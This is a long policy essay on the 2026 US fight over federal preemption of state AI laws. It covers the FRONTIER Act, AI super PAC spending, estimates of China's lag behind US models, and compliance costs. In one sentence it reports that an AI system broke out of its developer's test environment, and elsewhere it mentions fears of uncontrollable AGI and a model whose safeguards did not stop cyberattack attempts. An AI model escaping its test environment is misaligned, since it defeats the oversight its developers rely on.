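In a framework dated March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, officials wrote that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. They also wanted to bar states from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models, a protection Google had sought a year earlier.

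The interstate argument is right that a strict state can affect the other 49. But Congress's power over interstate commerce lets it replace state rules without requiring it to, and states regulate many products that cross their borders. The national security argument supports federal rules on matters such as weapons testing, but gives less support for making the federal standard minimally burdensome.

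The administration also seems to have learned from the Senate vote. Its framework would let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated abuse images. EPIC still called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said the framework underscored "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

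### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to trade preemption for federal safety duties in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published in June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and would have required disclosure and outside audits from frontier developers. It would also have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

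The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia was still arguing against a three-year limit in December, when he told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

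Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Its duties rise with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office:

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
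| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also hire a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

Breaking these duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The frontier laws in California, New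 York and Illinois include no comparable power.

In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's staff named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute they had in mind. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws would survive. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing.

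The sponsors mostly argued against a patchwork of state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, six of them explained the bill without mentioning China. Obernolte said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used competition with foreign adversaries to argue for rules. An AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and she said innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

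The bill is a useful test of what preemption's supporters want because it would replace the patchwork of state laws with one national rule for frontier models, but with heavier duties than those laws impose. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though he wanted some flaws fixed. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support, but this is weak evidence of opposition, since an association may have many reasons to stay quiet.

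On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a new summary that changed Section 9 to floor preemption. States could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one, and only weaker laws would be preempted. This removes most of what industry would have gained from the trade, because a developer could still face a stricter rule in any state that passed one. Courts would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective overall if, for example, it required tougher audits than the federal act but allowed slower incident reporting.

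### The case for one national rule

The best arguments for a single national rule do not mention China. Schruers told the December panel that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict collecting the personal information needed to do it. States may also define an AI product differently, so one state's law can cover a company that another's does not. He said that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and that some services might withdraw from states with difficult laws. He also said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonized national approach.

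These costs are real but come mainly from laws on children's online safety and consumer products, and the FRONTIER Act would not preempt laws protecting minors. It would preempt rules on catastrophic risk, where state laws differ least because New York and Illinois largely followed California. A narrow bill would therefore do little about Schruers's best example, and a bill broad enough to fix it would face the objections that defeated the moratorium.

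The case for federal rules is stronger for the most dangerous models. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons, and a model released from one state can cause harm in all of them. Fiefia himself wants the states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler replied to Schruers that Congress could match the strongest state protections in a federal law. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts that remained, as they already do.

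Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation, said on a panel in May that preemption gets harder as more states pass their own laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). On the same panel, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute linked the patchwork of state laws to the "global competitiveness" of American AI.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster.

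The estimate therefore depends on state laws slowing the adoption of AI, preemption speeding it up again, faster adoption raising productivity, and the government collecting tax on the extra income. Wagener's figures for adoption and productivity are CCIA's own assumptions, and no independent body produced the estimate. If state laws delay adoption half as much as he assumes, most of the gain shrinks roughly in proportion. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only the 131 that became law can bind a company deciding whether to use AI.

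The $600 billion is an estimate of what the Treasury might gain, so it also leaves out what people would lose if states could no longer prevent certain harms. It has little bearing on the lead over China, because faster adoption of AI by American businesses would help the economy but would not necessarily speed up the training of frontier models.

### Advertisements and paid videos

Outside Congress, the industry relied more on the argument about China. Advertisements for the moratorium warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Meta had been paying for similar messages for years through the American Edge Project. The group is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of its reported $85 million came from Meta.

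*Wired* reported that influencers also took industry money to make videos about China. Viewers may take such a video for a personal opinion if the payment is not obvious, whereas a television advertisement carries its sponsor's name. Like the slogans, a short video can make Chinese AI look threatening without explaining which American law would help China.

### Super PACs

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that promised to oppose policies that help China, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to filings reviewed by *Fortune* and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the two investors' political giving over the whole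 election cycle at $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and that of Brockman and his wife at $50 million.

Some of the network's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

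Its main rival, Public First, supports stricter safeguards and is also funded with AI money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The table uses figures from Stan and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

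| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| New York's 12th District primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, counted with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's clearest victory was the defeat of Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in the June primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group's spending did not lead to the election of an opponent of regulation. Some of the advertisements attacked Bores for his earlier job at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. That issue mattered to Democratic voters in Manhattan but had nothing to do with competition with China.

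The network also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

Leading the Future's 41 wins are less impressive than they look because it put most of its general election money into safe seats. The Intercept found that just 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. In one contested race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

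Winning candidates did not always support the network's agenda either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A super PAC can still gain access to lawmakers by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, and blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one.

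Meta, which has its own super PACs, concentrated on the states. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year, beginning in Texas and Illinois. This made sense after the moratorium failed, because a company that cannot get Congress to override state laws can still try to influence the legislators who write them.

The China argument did not address many voters' concerns about AI. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. People who fear for their jobs or electricity bills may blame the AI industry even if they want America to lead in AI.

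### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI and data centers. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed overriding state laws, and 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to prohibit preemption. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that broad preemption is now unlikely.

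Strict federal rules face obstacles too. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and further from the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump postponed an order on federal testing of AI models, and in September he told technology executives that "we're leading now over China and everyone else" and that he wanted to keep it that way (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats in the new year*). In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described him as resisting anything that might hinder the industry.

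Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that the threat of a veto could push Congress toward light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Among the December panelists, Butler and Fiefia doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year, while Schruers expected some federal action but was unsure how much it would cover.

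If Congress deadlocks, the states will keep writing the rules. Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments, so the patchwork of state laws that the industry complains about will probably grow. Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models, but she had released only a summary by the end of November.

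## Whether the claims about China, the lead and the cost of rules hold up

### What China is trying to do

Lobbyists, senators and the president all cited China during the fight over preemption, but they said little about what the Chinese government wants from AI. Its main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, in which the State Council tells officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative sets no date for building AGI.

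That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, repeated the initiative and called on China to capture the high ground in industrial uses of AI. Chinese leaders also talk about *tongyong rengong zhineng*, as the Politburo did in April 2023. Translators render the phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so English readers can take the same sentence to be about a race to AGI or about chatbot policy.

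Chinese companies talk about AGI more like American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and Zhipu, the Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, says its mission is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the real goal was superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Companies make such statements partly to attract investors and staff. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing center, put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $105 million, although investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026.

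Analysts disagree about which of these signals matters most. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Kyle Chan and his colleagues at RAND wrote in 2025 that Chinese state support covers every layer of the AI industry, from chips to applications, and would probably speed up the industry's progress.

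Others think deploying AI and pursuing AGI are one project. William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied Wuhan's program to build AI into the city's industry and services, and described it in 2025 as an alternative route to AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics pointed out that the commission gave little evidence of a comparable Chinese program.

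China's published plans fit a contest over AI adoption better than a race to AGI, but Chinese companies could reach AGI even if their government isn't aiming for it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether whoever reaches AGI first would gain a permanent advantage.

### How far behind Chinese models are

China's intentions matter less if its models are too far behind to take the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into an index of model ability. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

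CAISI (2026) reached a similar figure in a report published in May. It had tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated each model's ability with a method used to score school exams, which accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

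Two months later, the gap seemed to close. On July 16, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with the estimates of a six-to-12-month lead that had reassured American policymakers. Kimi K3 also ranked third on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, still described the American lead as "narrow and fragile".

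Reports that autumn contradicted each other. On October 5, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on LiveBench, a test of general question answering, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) called this a record low. Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, partly because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. Recent changes to the index's tests had set Chinese models back slightly, so the two dates are not fully comparable.

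### Why the estimates differ

The smallest estimates of the gap come from comparing test scores as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and Abiri relies on the previous edition, in which the gap fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Scores on older tests bunch together near the top, so a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in ability. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

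Developers can also choose the tests that suit them. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it looked eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing results, and some were private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. CAISI is also a US government body, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But Epoch AI, which is independent, finds a similar average gap over the long run.

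Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is a mistake to measure years of progress with one set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. A test from 2024 may no longer distinguish between the best models of 2026, and one written for 2026 may be too hard for older models to score on at all.

Converting test scores into a lag in months is also difficult because developers release models at intervals and two models rarely score the same. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the blogger scaling01, describes the options. Matching a Chinese model to the next stronger American one understates the lag, matching it to the next weaker one overstates it, and fitting smooth trend lines to both countries avoids the choice. For example, in British government tests of cyber ability, DeepSeek's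 V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Matching it to GPT-5 gives a lag of eight months, and matching it to Claude Opus 4.5 gives five.

The same difficulty appears in Epoch AI's own figures. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, with an average gap of eight index points. But its page on the frontier trend shows the best score rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. The two lags probably differ because the frontier jumps when a new model comes out. Right after a jump the gap in points is large, even though the last comparable American model may be only a few months old.

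The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. If an American company published the best open model, the first gap could shrink without any progress in China. A Chinese company could also keep its best model private, and a comparison of open models would miss it.

The gap is different again for cyber ability, where *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to 10 through most of 2025. The institute used 70 narrow tests, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a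 similar figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber tasks than overall, matching a February 2026 model on cyber and a December 2025 model in general.

Kimi K3 shows how much the measured lead depends on which skill is tested. A week after its release, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never built an attack that let it run its own code on the target. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. The testers called the results preliminary, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on the 41 browser tasks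 alone.

The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks compared with its general ability. American developers block many cyber requests, so a company copying their models would get few good examples to learn from. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models aggressively. If the accusation is right, China has kept close to the US partly through access to American models, and that may not help it take the lead.

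| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on a general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as CAISI read them | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 2 months |
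| AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| The Business Times | Best Chinese and US models on LiveBench | 3% of the score |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and US models, late 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

The best-supported range for the US lead is therefore about four to eight months. A gap that small makes it reasonable to think that China could take the lead (premise 2). It does not show that China is about to do so, since the gap has lasted through more than three years of Chinese gains.

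Some of the other evidence for an imminent Chinese lead is weak. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, examines claims that China will win through talent, electricity or data. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

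Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely regulate, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, premise 2 can justify rejecting a rule however large the lead is, because a two-month lead can be called too small to risk and a ten-month lead could still shrink.

### Whether a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson dispute premise 1, that leadership brings a large and lasting advantage. They argue that the space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI has no finish line. In their view, a country could win a military contest for good only by permanently disabling the other country, through conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. They think officials who want that should say so openly.

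The main evidence offered for the view that a leader's faster progress can also speed up its competitors is that knowledge about AI spreads between companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through problems in steps. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

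Abiri draws the same conclusion from the shrinking gaps in benchmark scores. If advantages disappear in months, he argues, it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for them.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than either article makes. Each new ability spreads within months, but the United States has stayed ahead for years because its companies keep producing new ones. A country that always gets powerful cyber tools half a year early has a real advantage, even if other countries later get the same tools. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having at the margin, but they deny that it justifies exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive.

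They also concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that competitors cannot copy from a paper. A defender of the race narrative can reply that frontier AI also depends on a vast supply of chips and data centers. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 shifted the competition toward algorithms, where Chinese companies can innovate, but Qian still thinks chips and memory are what limit China.

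If the American lead rests on computing power, premise 1 becomes stronger, but the case against safety rules does not, because requiring an American company to publish a safety plan does not reduce the number of chips it owns. Arbel and Tokson themselves say policymakers may reasonably look for a lasting lead in chip design, data centers and electricity.

Superintelligence is a harder case for them. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but argue that building it before anyone can control it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". This will not reassure someone who expects China to build it regardless, since American restraint would then remove only one of the two sources of danger. Their argument better supports an agreement between the two countries, or using some of the lead to work on safety, than not caring who is ahead.

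### What the laws cost a frontier developer

There are few hard figures on premise 3, that a rule would slow American developers enough to matter. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, or around 4%. But that estimate was for products such as hiring software, and it came four years before the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models.

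If complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code took 50 full-time staff at $500,000 a year each, plus another $25 million a year for outside testing, lawyers and audits, it would cost $50 million a year. These numbers are rough assumptions and probably too high, since the major companies already claim to do much of what SB 53 requires.

Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. The assumed cost of $50 million a year is less than 0.1% of that, and a cost five times higher would still be less than 0.4%. Over three years, the assumed cost would total 1.5% of $10 billion, the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for the largest developers.

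Compliance would take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. A $50 million compliance cost would be a tenth of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Such a company could probably comply with fewer people, but some costs, such as writing a plan and setting up incident reporting, do not shrink much with size. This is a better argument for the thresholds in the laws than for having no law.

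The financial cost of compliance also understates the burden if the work takes up scarce researchers, since the people who can test whether a model is dangerous may be the same people who can make it more capable. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff. If a company that small can stay within months of the frontier, moving a few dozen people to safety work is unlikely to decide who leads, though DeepSeek has the advantage of following others.

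The companies' choices are also some evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with binding EU law, so the signatures do not prove that the code costs little to follow, though they do suggest that three leading developers found it bearable while competing with Chinese ones.

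Abiri argues that rules often help innovation. He writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance and that clear rules reduce the uncertainty that holds back investment. He also cites research on environmental law. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that good regulation can prompt innovations that offset its cost, and a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

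The 2017 finding is more useful here because premise 3 fails if the costs of regulation are small, whether or not regulation also brings gains. Abiri's claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" leaves out the subsidies and years of engineering behind both companies. Car manufacturing is also a loose comparison for AI, where the leaders change every few months and the main concern is lost time.

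### A delay of 30 or 90 days

Suppose a rule makes every new frontier model wait 30 or 90 days for a government review, and an American developer releases three major models a year, each taking about four months of work. For comparison, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June. Suppose also that the American lead is four or eight months, that Chinese developers keep their present pace, and that nobody reviews their models.

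If the developer keeps training its next model during the review, every release moves back by the same amount. The public lead shrinks by 30 or 90 days once, and the loss doesn't grow with later releases. On Epoch AI's index, where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, 30 days equals about 1.2 points and 90 days about 3.5.

If all development stops during each review, the company loses time in every cycle. A 30-day stop lengthens a cycle of about 122 days to 152, so the company loses a fifth of its pace, or about 72 days a year. A 90-day stop lengthens the cycle to 212 days, and the company loses about 155 days a year.

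| Rule | Starting lead of 4 months | Starting lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, training continues | 3 months, then steady | 7 months, then steady |
| 90-day review, training continues | 1 month, then steady | 5 months, then steady |
| 30-day review, all work stops | 1.6 months after a year; gone after about 20 months | 5.6 months after a year; gone after about 40 months |
| 90-day review, all work stops | Gone after about 9 months | 2.9 months after a year; gone after about 19 months |

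The example supports premise 3 for some rules. A mandatory 90-day stop would give China the lead within about a year and a half, even on the more favorable estimate. A 90-day wait with training under way would leave a lead of one to five months, and a single strong Chinese release could erase a one-month lead.

The evidence does not support premise 3 for the laws the industry has faced since 2025. SB 53, the RAISE Act as Hochul signed it and Illinois's SB 315 require no waiting period or official approval. In the table, their effect is close to zero. Even the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model applies only in emergencies, not in routine reviews.

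Several of the assumptions exaggerate the loss. A developer can test a model while it is still in training, so part of the review might overlap with work that would have happened anyway. If Chinese companies learn by distilling American releases, delaying those releases also delays their source material, and some of the gap would survive. Training would continue during a review, so a company's most capable internal system would be no less advanced, and that system matters most if the contest is about recursive self-improvement.

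A 90-day review could still slow later training at a company that pays for its next model with revenue from the last one, even if nobody stopped work. While the model waits, it earns nothing, and its developer learns nothing from customers using it. The size of the slowdown is hard to estimate without the companies' accounts.

The gap between the United States and China has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, though no American rule delayed a release in that time. Chip supplies, new techniques and the timing of releases have so far affected the gap far more than state law has. A small regulatory effect would be difficult to detect against swings of that size, so claims to have observed one are hard to support.

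### Chinese rules and whom they burden

Premise 4 is that a rule would not slow Chinese developers equally. In one respect China is already stricter than any American state. Its 2023 rules require security assessments and algorithm filings for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and a 2024 technical standard gives the details. A company needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content covers attacks on the state and the socialist system.

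These duties mainly protect the Communist Party, but developers bear the cost of complying. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concluded in a 2023 study that controlling information was the central goal of China's AI rules, though some provisions also protect workers and consumers. He and Scott Singer argued in 2025 that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about China's economy and technology, and loosens it when it feels behind. If they are right, a race with the United States tends to weaken Chinese regulation too.

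China's other rules protect the public more directly. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in its files. Labels help people recognize fakes, and the markers also help the authorities trace where content came from. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover companion chatbots and similar products. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and bring in a person if a user talked about suicide. It would also have barred content that endangered national security.

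Few of these duties slow the training of a frontier model. The 2023 rules apply when a company launches a chatbot for the public in mainland China, but they exempt research and services not offered to the public there. A developer can therefore train a model and publish its weights for foreign users without passing the test.

They also do little about the dangers that American safety bills target. A Chinese standards body's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses biological weapons and loss of control, but compliance is voluntary. When the American and British testers asked Kimi K3 to develop cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models.

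So premise 4 is largely true of safety testing, because Chinese developers have no legal duty equivalent to the one in SB 1047. But how much the imbalance matters depends on premise 3. A duty that takes American companies almost no time to meet gives China almost no advantage, even if no Chinese company complies.

### Whether state laws reach Chinese models

State laws do not exempt foreign companies. SB 53 covers developers based on how much computing power they use, and its heavier duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Alibaba is far above that threshold. Z.ai, with $105 million in revenue in 2025, was far below it, so it would not have to publish a safety plan even if California could fully enforce the law in Beijing. An American startup with the same revenue would also be exempt from that duty. Lawmakers adopted the revenue threshold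 largely to protect small American companies.

SB 53's computing threshold could also leave out some Chinese models. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company short of chips has a strong incentive to get good results with less computing. If Chinese developers come close to the frontier below that threshold, the law will not cover models about as capable as some it covers. The exclusion of capable models was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, and it is a reason to define covered models by what they can do.

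Enforcing state rules against Chinese developers is even harder. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for Alibaba. Penalties might be impossible to collect from a company with no American assets, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. A state has more power over a company that sells to local customers, has an office in the United States or, like Alibaba, lists its shares in New York.

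The developer of an open model may not need any presence in California. Once someone publishes the weights, American cloud companies can run the model for their own customers. California could regulate those hosts, but SB 53 applies to developers, and a host that did not train the model has no safety plan to publish. Lawmakers could require hosts to check the models they offer. This would close much of the gap, but it would somewhat burden the American startups that depend on cheap open models.

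OpenAI was therefore mostly right when it told Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to follow state law. The federal government has more tools than a state, since it could also block imports, restrict hosting or bar a company from the market. This is a fair argument for federal rules, but not for having no rules.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Premise 5 compares the harm of losing the lead with the harm a rule would prevent. Abiri argues that dropping safety rules weakens national security even by the standards of those who want to win the race. He sorts the dangers by how soon they might arrive, following Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, he fears cyberattacks and mass disinformation, and in the medium term, he fears models that help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, he fears that countries racing each other will deploy AGI systems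 they cannot control.

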